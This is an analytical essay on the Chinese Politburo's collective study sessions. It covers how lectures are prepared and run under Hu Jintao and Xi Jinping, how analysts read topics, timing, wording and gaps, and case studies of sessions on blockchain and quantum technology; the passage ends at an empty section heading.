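# The Chinese Politburo's collective study sessions: how they work and what they signal

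## How a study session is prepared and run

The Politburo is the leading body of the Chinese Communist Party. It has about 25 members, most of whom also run a province, a ministry or a Party department, and it normally meets once a month. Its Standing Committee, a smaller group at the top, handles day-to-day decisions. The General Secretary, who heads the Party, presides over both. Hu Jintao held the post from 2002 to November 2012, and Xi Jinping has held it since.

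The Center for Strategic Translation's *Glossary*, a reference work on Party vocabulary, distinguishes the Politburo's ordinary meetings from its collective study sessions (*jiti xuexi*) by purpose. At an ordinary meeting, members discuss new policies, review the progress of earlier ones and prepare larger Party conferences. At a study session, they hear a lecture on one subject, discuss it and listen to a speech by the General Secretary. The two usually take place on the same day. All seven study sessions between February 2025 and April 2026 fell on the date of an ordinary meeting, judging by People's Daily Online's *二十届中央政治局会议*, an official table of ordinary meetings, and *High Politics in China* (2026), a review of 2025 by the Takshashila Institution, an Indian think tank.

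### Origins

Lectures for the leadership are older than the study sessions. In 1980 the Party's Secretariat invited scientists to explain recent work in agriculture, energy, population and computing, and the physicist Qian Sanqiang gave the first talk, according to Chiculture's *Collective Learning at the Political Bureau*, a history of the practice from a Hong Kong educational website. Law followed in 1986, when the minister of justice asked Sun Guohua of Renmin University to lecture on what law is and what it is for. Gore (2020), in *The Chinese Communist Party Politburo Collective Study Sessions*, traces the demand for legal lectures to older officials who had spent years in prison without trial during the Cultural Revolution (1966–1976). Two of them were Peng Zhen, by then head of the legislature, and Xi Zhongxun, Xi Jinping's father. The law lectures soon lapsed but resumed in 1994,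 and the leaders heard twelve more by 2002, one or two a year.

Hu Jintao made study sessions routine within weeks of taking office. On 26 December 2002, two constitutional lawyers, Xu Chongde and Zhou Yezhong, lectured on the constitution at Zhongnanhai, the leadership compound in Beijing. Xu had helped to draft the constitutions of 1954 and 1982. The audience was all nine members of the Standing Committee and, according to Chiculture, 100 other leaders. Hu announced at the session that the practice would be permanent. The Politburo held 44 sessions in the next five years, about one every 40 days, and 33 in Hu's second term. *The CCP's Shifting Priorities* (Hart, 2021) puts the average up to June 2021 at about eight a year.

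### Choosing the topic

Published accounts of how a topic is chosen differ a little. Gore, citing a 2011 article in the news magazine *Outlook*, describes two routes. A Politburo member can propose a topic from the policy area he or she supervises, or a policy institution can submit one, such as the General Office (the Central Committee's administrative office) or one of the leading groups (in which senior officials coordinate policy across ministries). Hart describes the same two routes, but his Chinese source appeared within a day of Gore's, so the accounts are probably not independent. Older reports say that the Central Policy Research Office, the Central Committee's policy staff, chooses the topic. Zhengzhou Evening News' *政治局92次集体学习幕后揭秘* (2014), a press account of how the sessions work, repeats this and adds that top leaders sometimes name a topic themselves. These accounts are compatible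 if many people propose topics and the Research Office keeps the list.

Gore writes that the final decision on a topic "presumably" rests with the General Secretary, and Hart that Xi "likely" approves each one. Their inference is reasonable, because Xi chairs the sessions and many of the leading groups that feed topics into them, but no participant has described him approving a topic. Accounts often omit this uncertainty. The Center for Strategic Translation, for example, describes the topic as chosen by the General Secretary.

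Most topics are settled about three months ahead and some half a year ahead, but a few come up at short notice. The session of 28 April 2003 covered trends in science and technology and the use of science against SARS, which was then spreading in Beijing. It had three lecturers, while every other session of those years had two. Tanaka (2007), in *党中央政治局集団学習会の内幕*, infers that the organisers had planned a session on science and added SARS, along with a lecturer from the disease control centre, when the outbreak grew serious.

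### Three months of drafts and rehearsals

Most of what outsiders know about the preparation comes from one report, which the Chinese magazine *Xiaokang* published in March 2007 after interviewing General Office staff and former lecturers. Tanaka's note summarizes it. Lu's *The Collective Study Sessions of the Politburo* (2007) relies on it for the same steps, and the Zhengzhou paper was still citing the magazine seven years later. The agreement among these accounts is therefore weaker evidence than it seems, though lecturers who spoke to other reporters have described much the same process.

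The General Office is in overall charge. It assigns the topic to the ministry responsible for the subject, which assembles a team of researchers and picks a lecturer and a main author. The General Office must approve the lecturer and main author, who are not always the same person, before work starts. Sometimes two or more teams work on the same topic and the best prepared one delivers its text, which also gives the organisers a reserve if something goes wrong. The team criticises and rewrites its draft until no member objects, then submits it to the General Office and the Central Policy Research Office for approval. Before the session, the lecturer rehearses the full lecture two or three times in front of officials from the ministry and both offices, who comment on content, volume, tone and pace.

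The way speakers are chosen varies, according to *Where 'top student' has a new meaning* (Wu, Jiang and Li, 2011), a *China Daily* feature based on interviews with past lecturers. In the cases that the historian Zhang Baijia knew of, the General Office wrote directly to a research institution three to six months ahead, and the institution nominated the speaker. Huang Renwei of the Shanghai Academy of Social Sciences described a ministry asking several experts for outlines and choosing among them. Zhang's text went through at least three or four drafts.

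Qin Yaqing, a scholar of international relations at China Foreign Affairs University, was one of two lecturers on world politics and China's security on 23 February 2004. In an account that Gore quotes, he recalled spending four months and several mock seminars preparing his 45-minute lecture. The longest preparation on record was by Gao Peiyong and Fang Ning, two scholars at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, the state's main research body for the social sciences. The academy received the assignment, on conflicts "among the people", in 2007, and the two lectured in September 2010. Gao told reporters that the team held discussion meetings, visited the office that receives citizens' petitions and revised the text more than ten times.

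So much vetting leaves the lecturer little freedom. Jia Kang, an economist at a Finance Ministry institute who spoke on tax reform in January 2010, told Wu and colleagues that once the notes were fixed, a lecturer could not go beyond them. Zhou Dadi, who lectured on energy in 2005, said that a speaker could give a personal opinion but had to set out the competing views and tell the leaders which was the mainstream one. Zhang Baijia thought that scientists and economists had more freedom than people like himself, who spoke on politics and the Party, but Jia's experience suggests that the difference is small. Xu Yong, who lectured on village democracy in 2006, told a Chinese interviewer that to be chosen, a lecturer must be the top expert in the field and politically reliable.

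### Two hours in Huairen Hall

Sessions are usually held in a medium-sized meeting room with a fixed oval table in Huairen Hall, inside Zhongnanhai. Officials of ministerial rank sit nearest the door, followed by the ordinary Politburo members and then the Standing Committee, with the General Secretary opposite the lecturers. The General Secretary enters last, officials from the General Office and the ministry introduce the speakers to him, and he starts the session. Dress was relatively casual under Hu. Saunders (2007), in *The Chinese Politburo Hits the Books*, notes that Hu did not wear a suit and tie, and reports a Chinese scholar's remark that the organisers wanted the sessions to look like a graduate seminar.

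Under Hu, according to Lu, two lecturers spoke for 40 minutes each, followed by 30 minutes of questions and discussion and a 10-minute summing-up by Hu. Lecturers remember slightly different times, with 45 minutes for each talk and 20 for discussion, but in both accounts the approved text took up at least two thirds of the session. A lecture normally covered the history of a problem, then its present state, and ended with policy suggestions, which official reports call "work recommendations". The listeners had the text in front of them, and Huang Zongliang, a Peking University professor who spoke in June 2004, remembered hearing everyone turn the page at the same moment.

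The discussion was the part of a session that was not fully scripted. Hu asked Qin Yaqing the first question, about financial security, and discussed the subject with him alone afterwards. In December 2008, Zhang Baijia and Yang Qiubao argued that reform was getting harder, partly because other countries had become less friendly to China since the Soviet collapse. Some leaders disagreed, saying the early years had been the difficult ones. Officials who attended because the subject concerned their work did not join the discussion. A session could overrun if the members were interested. The one on the history of Chinese socialism, on 1 December 2004, lasted more than three hours, including over an hour of discussion.

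### What Xi changed

Xi has kept the lecture, the discussion and the closing speech, but he has followed the format less strictly than Hu did. The first change was to stop using pairs of lecturers. The last pair of academics in Gore's list of sessions spoke on 30 December 2013. When Qin Yaqing returned in October 2015 to speak on global governance, he was the only lecturer.

Serving officials began to lecture more often at the same time. In January 2013 the foreign minister, the minister of commerce and the head of the Party's international department spoke on foreign policy, and in April 2017 the governor of the central bank and two financial regulators spoke on financial security. Gore counts 35 lecturers from outside scholarship in Xi's first term and none in Hu's. That zero is too low, because his own list includes someone from the propaganda office that oversaw the internet in January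 2007 and someone from the banking regulator in August 2007, but the number still rose. *党中央政治局集団学習の概要* (Tanaka, 2014) summarises a July 2014 article in which Xinhua, the state news agency, defended the change. Xinhua argued that many senior officials had started as specialists and that each could report on the field he ran.

The same article presented "collective self-study" as another innovation. These sessions have no lecturer. The members read on their own beforehand, and several then speak about their own portfolios. On 31 January 2024, for example, the subject was "high-quality development", the Party's term for growth that puts efficiency and sustainability ahead of speed. Four members spoke and two more submitted written statements. Every Politburo under Xi has opened with a session of this general type, on the documents of the Party congress that had just ended, whereas Hu opened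 both of his with lectures on law.

Hart counts three field trips under Xi and none under Hu. On 30 September 2013 the members took two coaches to Zhongguancun, Beijing's technology district, where they toured an exhibition and heard a briefing from Wan Gang, the minister of science and technology, who had lectured to Hu's Politburo in 2004 as a university president. In January 2019 they went to the new-media building of the *People's Daily*, the Party's newspaper, and in June 2021 to Peking University and a former residence of Mao Zedong. Coverage on the evening television news ran nine minutes for the 2019 trip and almost thirteen for the 2021 trip.

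Xi's speeches also seem to be longer. The published text of his first, on 17 November 2012, runs to almost 7,000 Chinese characters, and one from November 2015 on Marxist political economy runs to 4,300. Gore estimates that reading them aloud would take 45 to 50 minutes and close to half an hour, respectively. He concludes that sessions under Hu were more of a genuine learning process and that those under Xi are closer to a "political charade". The evidence for so sharp a contrast is thin, because it rests on two speeches whose printed versions may not match what Xi said in the room. It also compares them with Hu's timetable, since nobody has published how long Hu actually spoke. Lu, writing while Hu was in office, already called each session a carefully scripted event, and the rehearsals date from Hu's time. The balance did change, because having one lecturer or none leaves more of the two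 hours for the members and above all for the General Secretary.

### How far outside the experts are

Lu found that more than half of the 87 people who lectured to the Politburo between December 2002 and August 2007 belonged to research institutes of the government, the Party or the army. Only 29 came from universities, and nine institutions in Beijing supplied 51 of the 87. English-language descriptions often call the lecturers outside experts. CSIS, a Washington think tank that translates the official summaries, describes the lecturer as "an outside academic or government expert", and in Lu's count the government experts outnumbered the academics.

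For the present Politburo, the 20th, the source is People's Daily Online's *二十届中央政治局集体学习*, a running table of its sessions. The table lists 24 up to April 2026 (the numbers reach 25, but there is no thirteenth), and sorting them by the lecturer's post gives this:

| Lecturer's post | Session numbers | Sessions |
|---|---|---|
| No lecturer; members spoke | 1, 2, 4, 11 | 4 |
| University | 3, 5, 10, 12, 17, 19, 20, 23 | 8 |
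| Institute or school run by the Party, the state or the military | 6, 7, 8, 9, 14, 18, 22, 24, 25 | 9 |
| Working department of the Party or the military | 15, 16, 21 | 3 |

Eight of the twenty lecturers came from universities, a slightly larger share than the third that Lu found under Hu. Classifying the lecturer at the twelfth session was a judgement call, because the listing describes a professor in charge of a state laboratory but names no university. The turn towards officials in Xi's first term has not continued steadily. Only three of the twenty lecturers came from departments that carry out policy, and the other nine were researchers or teachers employed by the Party, the state or the army.

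The lecturers' rank has changed more than the kinds of institution they come from. Saunders noted that in Hu's early sessions the organisers chose particular scholars rather than the heads of universities and think tanks. Of the eight lecturers from universities since 2022, four held leadership posts there: the president and a vice-president of Peking University, the Party secretary of Tsinghua University and a vice-president of a law university in Chongqing. Most of the lecturers from institutes were also directors or deputy directors. The lecturers come from outside the Politburo, but few are outsiders to the system it heads.

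### What is published

Xinhua publishes an official summary, the readout, within about a day of a session, and its proportions have hardly changed. Xinhua's *以更大的政治勇气和智慧深化改革 朝着十八大指引的改革开放方向前进* (2013), published on New Year's Day, covers Xi's second session, held the previous afternoon, 31 December 2012. It opens with the date, the topic and Xi's main message. One sentence names the two lecturers and records that they explained the subject and offered their views and suggestions. Another records that the members listened carefully and held a discussion. The rest summarises Xi's speech. People's Daily Online's table repeats the sentences about the lecturers and the members almost word for word for each of the twenty lectures since 2022.

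The readout gives the lecturers' names and topic but not the content of the lecture. The work recommendations and the discussion, including any disagreement, are not published. Television footage shows the members reading, highlighting and taking notes while an announcer reads out much the same text as the readout. Saunders concluded from the speed of publication that Hu's closing remarks were probably written in advance and so did not respond to what the lecturers or the members had just said. The exchanges with Qin Yaqing and Zhang Baijia, both under Hu, are known only because lecturers later talked to reporters.

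The Party occasionally releases the General Secretary's speech in full, at a time it chooses. The *People's Daily* printed Xi's first study-session speech two days after he gave it. His speech on Marxist political economy, from the session of 23 November 2015, appeared in the Party's theoretical journal *Qiushi* nearly five years later, in August 2020.

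## How analysts read the sessions, and how far the readings hold

Outsiders learn only a session's topic, date and lecturer, and a summary of the General Secretary's speech. What they can infer from this depends on why the leadership holds the sessions, and Lu's 2007 list of reasons is still the fullest. The lectures inform the members, but Lu thought their symbolic value was far greater. A session shows lower officials what the leadership cares about, and that they should study as their superiors do. Hu held a separate session on each of his new programmes, such as "building a new socialist countryside". Other sessions marked anniversaries or let leaders assess talented scholars. Jiang Xiaojuan, an economist who lectured in January 2003, later became a deputy director of the government's research office. Studying a subject together also makes it easier for the members to agree on it, and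 the sessions helped Hu's leadership look consultative and respectful of expertise.

Staff of the General Office told reporters that the sessions matter much more for carrying out decisions than for making them. They said the sessions' effect on governing "far exceeds their value in raising the quality of decision-making". If that is right, a session often comes late in the policy process, and some of the dates fit. According to Gore's list, the Politburo held a session on 29 May 2020 on how to implement the new Civil Code, one day after the legislature passed it.

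Saunders also thought that opening the series in December 2002 with a session on the constitution helped Hu consolidate his own position. Hu's predecessor, Jiang Zemin, had by then given up the Party's top post but still chaired the Central Military Commission, which commands the armed forces.

### How the message reaches officials

After the Politburo's November 2020 session on intellectual property, the head of China's patent office led its cadres in studying what Xi had said there. Hart gives this as an example of how ministries treat speeches on their own field. Drafters of later policies also quote the speeches, as two agencies did in their June 2021 guidelines on blockchain, 20 months after the session on that subject. Such a quotation shows that the speech was useful to the drafters, but the policy might have been the same without it.

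The speeches also reach bodies with little connection to the topic. After the session of 31 January 2024 on high-quality development, a study guide from the Beijing Institute of Technology (2024) listed Xi's remarks among nine compulsory readings for staff and students, and Fujian province's drug regulator included them in its Party reading pack. In May 2026 Nanjing University's Party school printed extracts from Xi's speech at the April session on disaster relief. Such wide circulation is routine and does not indicate that a session was unusually important.

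The official media tell the public how to read a topic. *时政新闻眼*, a state-media commentary column, ran a piece on the April 2026 session with a headline asking why the Politburo had chosen disaster relief. It said the choice "releases important information" and linked it to earlier sessions on energy security and public safety. People outside the Party also use the sessions. Lu noted that advocates of the rule of law could cite Hu's sessions on legal subjects as evidence that the leadership was on their side.

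All this supports analysts' basic assumption that the leadership intends the published part of a session as a signal. It is less clear how much a particular session reveals. In its introductions to translations of the 2024 readouts, CSIS called the sessions "important signals" of what the leadership cares about. Starting with the first session of 2025, it has written only that they "can signal" this.

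### Counting topics

The most common method is to sort the sessions by subject and compare periods. Hart put each of the 151 sessions up to June 2021 into one category. Gore sorted the 144 sessions up to October 2020 and let a session count in more than one category. The table shows Gore's figures, totaled for each leader, beside Hart's.

| Subject | Hart: Hu | Hart: Xi | Gore: Hu | Gore: Xi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
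| Economics and finance | 18 of 77 (23%) | 9 of 74 (12%) | 12 of 77 (16%) | 7 of 67 (10%) |
| Party affairs (Gore: Party building) | 10 of 77 (13%) | 17 of 74 (23%) | 9 of 77 (12%) | 8 of 67 (12%) |
| Security and military | 4 of 77 (5%) | 9 of 74 (12%) | 5 of 77 (6%) | 9 of 67 (13%) |
| Foreign affairs (Gore: global issues) | 0 of 77 | 6 of 74 (8%) | 11 of 77 (14%) | 4 of 67 (6%) |

Hart and Gore both find fewer sessions on economics and more on security under Xi, but they disagree about the trend in sessions on the Party. Hart's best-known result is that Party affairs overtook economics as the largest category. In Gore's table the share of Party building is flat, although he lists it in his text among the subjects that gained weight. Gore counts ideology and propaganda separately, and much of Hart's increase may come from sessions that Gore filed there or under history.

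Analysts differ on how many sessions under Hu dealt with foreign affairs. Hart finds none, and explains in a note that some sessions compared China with other countries but none was explicitly about its relations with them or about the wider world. Yet Lu lists the topic on 23 February 2004 as "World order and China's security environment", which Hart may have counted under security. Saunders, who had only the first 32 sessions to sort, called five international and six a mixture of domestic and international. Lu found that two of the first 43 dealt exclusively with the world outside China. Each of these counts is defensible, but a reader who saw only one would get a misleading idea of how much attention Hu's Politburo paid to the world.

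The small number of sessions is as much of a problem as the categories. In Gore's table, science and technology accounts for 2 of 44 sessions (4.5 per cent) in Hu's first term, 1 of 33 (3.0 per cent) in his second, 2 of 43 (4.7 per cent) in Xi's first, and 4 of 24 (16.7 per cent) in the part of Xi's second that Gore covers. The share more than tripled between Xi's first and second terms, but the difference comes from two additional sessions in a shorter period. With one fewer science and technology session, the share for his second term would be 12.5 per cent. Hu's first term also included a session on internet technology and internet culture, in January 2007, which Gore seems to have classed as something else. Counting it would raise that term's share to 6.8 per cent.

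Later sessions make the increase more credible than it was in 2020. People's Daily Online's table lists 24 sessions between October 2022 and April 2026. Three of them, on basic research, artificial intelligence and future industries, clearly belong under science and technology, and a fourth, on new energy technology, arguably does. Three or four in 24 is close to Gore's last figure.

Hart attributes the change in topics partly to Xi's own agenda and partly to China's development, since a richer country with interests abroad has less need to concentrate on growth. Even a reliable count of topics can't show how much each contributed.

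### Timing

The Party celebrates its founding on 1 July and the army its own on 1 August. Under Xi, the sessions just before those dates have followed the two anniversaries closely. These are the subjects in eight of the years, from Gore's list, People's Daily Online's table and the CSIS summaries for 2022:

| Year | June session | July session |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 | Anti-corruption institutions | The war against Japan |
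| 2016 | Political life inside the Party | Military reform |
| 2018 | The Party's political building | Ending the armed forces' paid services |
| 2019 | The Party's original mission | Reform of military policy |
| 2020 | The Party's organisational line | Military modernisation |
| 2022 | Corruption in the Party | Military personnel |
| 2023 | Adapting Marxism to China | Military governance |
| 2024 | Party discipline | Border, coastal and air defence |

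Hu's Politburo followed this pattern less closely. It studied the Party's capacity to govern in June 2004 and the army's founding uprising in July 2007, but it studied energy in June 2005 and sport in July 2008, two weeks before the Beijing Olympics.

Within days of the session of 24 July 2023, on "military governance", Xi replaced the commanders of the Rocket Force, the service that runs China's missiles, and a long purge of senior generals followed. The session was at most a weak warning of these dismissals. A session on the armed forces was to be expected in late July whether or not a purge was coming, so only the narrower choice of governance could have been a clue. The sessions of 2018 and 2019 also dealt with how the forces run themselves, and no comparable wave of dismissals followed. Preparation normally takes about three months, so the topic was probably chosen in the spring, and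 nobody has shown that Xi had decided on the dismissals by then.

The phrase has come into regular use. In Xinhua's readout of the 30 July 2026 session on modernising defence, Xi again calls for stronger military governance, this time in a passage about cooperation between the military and civilian authorities. The readout also mentions that the session fell on the eve of Army Day and includes Xi's greetings to the troops.

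A session's date is more informative when no anniversary explains it. On 25 April 2014 the Politburo studied national security, ten days after Xi announced his "comprehensive national security concept" at the first meeting of a new commission. Gore reads the session as a way to focus attention on the idea, and nothing in the calendar would otherwise explain the date.

### Wording

Party texts consist largely of set phrases, so analysts can search earlier readouts, congress reports and plans for each one to see whether it is new, has moved up or has disappeared. The Takshashila Institution's review of 2025 explains several of these phrases. "Bottom-line thinking" means preparing for the worst while working for the best. The "Fengqiao experience" means settling disputes in the neighbourhood before they reach higher authorities, which requires surveillance.

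The wording of a readout can reveal things that a count of topics misses. People's Daily Online lists the session of 31 January 2024 under high-quality development, but the readout's headline put "new quality productive forces", Xi's term for production based on advanced technology, first. The phrase was already in use by then. The study guide from the Beijing Institute of Technology also lists an article of 29 January on how often it was coming up at the annual meetings of provincial assemblies. Xi was giving more weight to a term that officials already knew they should use, not introducing it.

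Hindsight can make a speech look like a list of future session topics, just as it misleads about dates. At the session of 28 February 2025, on public safety, Xi named several fields that needed more work in one passage, including disaster relief, the security of networks and AI, workplace safety, and food and drug safety. The Politburo studied AI two months later and disaster relief in April 2026, but no published session since the speech has covered workplace safety or food and drug safety.

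Analysts also need to read a phrase alongside the surrounding text and nearby sessions. Saunders found that foreign newspapers gave the most coverage to two of Hu's early sessions, one that referred to wider democratic participation and one that seemed to hint at a freer media. But both remarks came in heavily ideological passages, and two sessions reaffirming the Party's Marxist foundations followed the one that mentioned democracy.

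Analysts are also comparing official selections from the speeches, so a phrase missing from a readout may still have been in the speech. More of a speech may appear much later. In June 2026 the Party published two volumes of Xi's writings on Party building, which include parts of his speeches at the study sessions of 17 November 2012 and 30 June 2014. According to Xinhua's guide to the volumes, some of the 102 pieces had never appeared before.

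### Silence

Saunders also found that none of the first 32 sessions covered popular protest, corruption, Taiwan, relations with the United States or regional cooperation in Asia, and that Japan was the only country Hu's published remarks mentioned by name. He did not conclude that the leaders were indifferent to these matters, and later sessions support his caution. Corruption became a regular subject under Xi. Taiwan and the United States still do not appear in any topic in People's Daily Online's table for the present Politburo, though both plainly concern its members. Such subjects may be too sensitive for a publicised lecture.

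Since 2024, some whole sessions have also gone unreported. People's Daily Online's table skips the 13th session of the 20th Politburo, going from the 12th, on 29 February 2024, to the 14th, on 27 May. A reading pack that the University of Science and Technology of China issued to its Party members on 8 May 2024 also lists no study session between a Politburo meeting and the next item, Xi's instructions about a road collapse in Guangdong. The CSIS list skips the 26th session, going from the 25th, on 28 April 2026, to the 27th, on 30 July.

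Aboluowang's *中共政治局第26次集体学习秘而不宣* (2026), reposted from the *Epoch Times*, a newspaper hostile to the Party, names the 13th and 26th as the only sessions of this Politburo that state media did not report. The same two sessions are missing from the official lists. The numbering implies that both took place, but their dates, subjects and lecturers are unknown, as is the reason for withholding this information.

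Some outlets have read more into such gaps. NTD's *Xi Jinping Missing From Public View* (2026), from the same media group as the *Epoch Times*, linked the lack of a reported Politburo meeting in May 2026 to Xi's ten-day absence from public view and to speculation about trouble in the top leadership. People's Daily Online's table of ordinary meetings lists none for May 2026, but it lists none for May 2025 either, so a month without an announced meeting is not in itself a break in routine.

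The two missing sessions do affect the other methods. They make up 2 of 27, and some categories in Gore's table contain only two sessions for a whole five-year term. The Party is also unlikely to have picked them at random. Analysts sometimes add further gaps. Takshashila's review covers the 2025 sessions on public safety, AI, religion and the internet but leaves out the fifth, held on 30 June, on Party discipline and the rules against extravagance and bureaucratic habits among officials.

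### Learning or staging

All four methods treat a session as a message. Analysts separately dispute whether the sessions also teach the leaders anything. Gore argues most sharply that they don't, charging that Xi has turned them into something like a "political charade". He points to the length of Xi's speeches, and argues that because Xi closes each session by laying down policy on its subject, no lecturer can feel that he is really teaching him. Gore's example is the November 2015 session on Marxist political economy. Gu Hailiang, a senior education official, gave the lecture, but the Party later published Xi's text as a policy statement.

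Lecturers from Hu's time give a different account. Zhang Li, who directed a research centre at the Ministry of Education, spoke on education reform in August 2006 and recalled "a heated discussion" about poor rural schools and their teachers. Afterwards the government raised subsidies for poor rural students, and some teacher-training universities stopped charging tuition. Zhang believed the lecture had helped bring this about.

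The only evidence for that is the order of events, as Zhang recalled it in an October 2007 Xinhua article praising the sessions. He also worked for the ministry responsible for the subject, which may already have been working on both measures. Still, his account suggests how a session could affect policy without changing anybody's mind about the subject. A ministry that has spent months preparing a lecture can present its proposals to the whole Politburo at once, including the members who must agree to fund them.

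Zhang's memories and Xi's printed speeches do not allow a fair comparison of Hu and Xi. The lecturers who described real discussion all spoke under Hu, while Gore's case against Xi rests on published texts, which would look much the same whether or not a lively argument preceded them. Lu also points out that senior officials can invite experts to private talks or workshops whenever they like, so even if members learned nothing from a session, that would not show they had stopped taking advice.

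## The sessions on technology, 2003 to 2026

Technology policy produces dated plans, regulations and project launches, so it is a good field for checking whether a study session comes before or after a policy. The table lists the sessions on technology and the internet since 2003. Entries up to October 2020 come from Gore, with some names respelled, and entries from 2023 onward come from People's Daily Online.

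| Date | Topic | Lecturer |
|---|---|---|
| 28 April 2003 | Trends in science and technology; science against SARS | Wang Enge, Chinese Academy of Sciences; Xue Lan, Tsinghua University; Zeng Guang, disease control centre |
| 27 December 2004 | Science and technology strategy to 2020 | Sun Honglie, Chinese Academy of Sciences; Wan Gang, Tongji University |
| 23 January 2007 | Internet technology and internet culture | Li Wufeng, external propaganda office; Cao Shumin, telecoms research academy |
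| 30 May 2011 | Strategic emerging industries | Xue Lan, Tsinghua University; Feng Fei, State Council research centre |
| 30 September 2013 | Innovation-driven development (at Zhongguancun) | Wan Gang, minister of science and technology |
| 9 October 2016 | Making China an "internet power" | Wei Shaojun, Tsinghua University |
| 8 December 2017 | Big data | Mei Hong, Beijing Institute of Technology |
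| 31 October 2018 | Artificial intelligence | Gao Wen, Peking University |
| 24 October 2019 | Blockchain | Chen Chun, Zhejiang University |
| 16 October 2020 | Quantum technology | Xue Qikun, Tsinghua University |
| 18 October 2021 | Digital economy | Lü Jian, Nanjing University |
| 21 February 2023 | Basic research | Gong Qihuang, Peking University |
| 29 February 2024 | New energy technology and energy security | Liu Jizhen, state laboratory for new-energy power systems |
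| 25 April 2025 | Artificial intelligence | Zheng Nanning, Xi'an Jiaotong University |
| 28 November 2025 | Online governance | Shi Jianzhong, China University of Political Science and Law |
| 30 January 2026 | Future industries | Yu Xiaohui, China Academy of Information and Communications Technology |

Gore dates the quantum session to 17 October, but a Peking University reading pack for Party members dates it to 16 October. Xinhua released the readout on the 17th, which probably explains the difference. Neither of the two later sessions on the CSIS list was about technology.

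From 2018 to 2021, the Politburo held a study session on technology every October. No official has explained the pattern, and the technology sessions since then have been scattered across the year.

### From broad strategy to single technologies

Hart observed that the science topics under Hu were broad, while Xi's Politburo had studied particular technologies: big data, AI, blockchain and quantum technology. In December 2004, for example, Hu's Politburo heard about the whole strategy for a national science plan to 2020 while officials were still drafting it. They had begun in 2003, and the government published the plan in February 2006. It ranged from water supply to large aircraft and a moon programme. This is the clearest case in the table of a session that came before the policy. The May 2011 session came after the State Council, China's cabinet, had chosen seven "strategic emerging industries"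 in October 2010.

Hu and Xi differ less clearly than Hart's examples suggest. Hu's Politburo studied the internet in 2007, and Xi's studied innovation in 2013 and basic research in 2023, topics as general as any under Hu. The four sessions Hart cites on single technologies all took place between December 2017 and October 2020, so the change he describes occurred mainly in the first three years of the 19th Politburo.

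Hart also notes that these technologies match the priorities of Made in China 2025, an industrial plan from 2015, but the match is loose. The plan covers ten sectors, and all four technologies fall under one of them, new-generation information technology. The plan does not mention blockchain. It does include aircraft, ships, railway equipment and medicine, but none of these had its own session. Many ministries and provinces can use the four technologies, which may be a better reason to put them before the whole Politburo.

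Conflict with the United States probably mattered too. Washington cut the telecoms company ZTE off from American components in April 2018 and restricted sales to its larger rival Huawei in May 2019. But the leadership was worried about foreign technology before then. Wei Shaojun, a chip specialist, gave the lecture at the October 2016 session on making China an internet power.

### Blockchain

A blockchain is a record that many computers hold in identical copies. New entries go into blocks, each tied mathematically to the one before, so anyone with a copy can detect a change to an old entry. The first large use was bitcoin, a digital currency without a central bank.

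At the session of 24 October 2019, Xi called for China to treat blockchain as an important breakthrough point for its own innovation in core technologies. He wanted the country to lead the field and play a larger part in setting international standards. He mostly named administrative and commercial uses, such as lending to small firms, tracking goods through supply chains and sharing data between government departments. He also asked for regulation, and for officials to apply internet law to blockchain. The readout does not mention bitcoin, though it lists "digital asset trading" among the fields where blockchain was already in use.

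Xinhua released the readout on Friday 25 October. Within about a day the price of bitcoin rose from roughly $7,500 to more than $10,000. When the Chinese stock markets reopened on Monday, shares in dozens of companies with some connection to blockchain rose by the daily limit of 10 per cent. The *People's Daily* warned the same day that innovation in blockchain was not the same as speculation in virtual currencies. By late November, after regulators in Shanghai and elsewhere had again acted against virtual currency exchanges, bitcoin was trading below its price on the day of the session.

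The government had a blockchain policy well before Xi spoke. A national plan for information technology mentioned blockchain in December 2016, and the Cyberspace Administration, the internet regulator, began requiring blockchain services to register in February 2019. A state-backed network for blockchain applications started trials nine days before the session.

After the Politburo's session on blockchain, the state planning agency included the technology in its definition of "new infrastructure" in April 2020, and the five-year plan of March 2021 made it one of seven priority digital industries. In June 2021, guidelines from the industry ministry and the Cyberspace Administration cited Xi's speech and set a target of three to five internationally competitive blockchain companies by 2025. Blockchain had previously been one item in a long list of new technologies, and it was now a priority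 with its own targets. The session may have caused some of this change, but officials may also have already decided to promote blockchain, and the Politburo may have studied it for that reason.

The traders had badly misread the speech. In May 2021 a State Council committee on financial stability promised to crack down on bitcoin mining and trading. On 24 September the central bank and nine other agencies published a notice declaring all business in virtual currencies illegal, including services that foreign exchanges offered online to people in China.

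Xi's praise for blockchain in October 2019 left the existing bans on bitcoin in place. Regulators had barred banks from dealing in bitcoin in 2013 and had shut the domestic exchanges in 2017. A shared ledger whose operators are registered with the state is useful to a government that wants better records, but a currency that anyone can send abroad weakens its controls on capital. Given the bans, Xi's remarks were little reason to buy bitcoin.

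### Quantum technology

Quantum technology uses the behaviour of single particles, such as their ability to be in a combination of states. Researchers hope to build computers that solve some problems far faster than ordinary ones. They are also developing more precise sensors and ways to send encryption keys so that any eavesdropping can be detected.

At the session of 16 October 2020, Xi said that quantum technology was strategically important and could overturn existing technologies. He said that China had real strength in the field but also many weaknesses. He asked for an overall strategy, secure funding, more trained researchers and closer work between laboratories and companies, and wanted quantum communication to grow into an industry. The lecturer was Xue Qikun, a physicist best known for experiments on the electrical behaviour of very thin magnetic films, rather than Pan Jianwei,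 who led China's quantum satellite project.

By then China had been paying for quantum research for well over a decade. "Quantum control" was one of four basic research programmes in the 2006 science plan, which the Politburo had heard about in December 2004. The five-year plan of 2016 listed quantum communication and quantum computing among the country's major science projects. China launched the Micius satellite in August 2016. A quantum communication line of about 2,000 kilometres between Beijing and Shanghai opened in September 2017, and work began on a national laboratory in Hefei the same year. In December 2020, seven weeks after the session, Pan's team announced that its prototype computer Jiuzhang had done a calculation far beyond the reach of ordinary supercomputers. The session cannot have had anything to do with this result, because such an experiment takes years.

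The five-year plan of March 2021 was more specific than its predecessor. It called for quantum communication within cities, between cities and through open air, for a prototype of a general-purpose quantum computer and a practical quantum simulator, and for advances in precision measurement. Quantum information came second, after AI, in the plan's list of frontier fields.

The session was probably meant to explain to the members, and then to the public, a priority that the Party's drafters had already largely settled. It came five months before the legislature's plan, but that plan followed recommendations that the Party's Central Committee had adopted on 29 October 2020, only thirteen days after the session. Those recommendations already named quantum information directly after AI, and their drafting group had been at work since April. Since a session usually takes three months to prepare,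 the lecture and the recommendations must have been prepared at the same time.

### The digital economy and future industries

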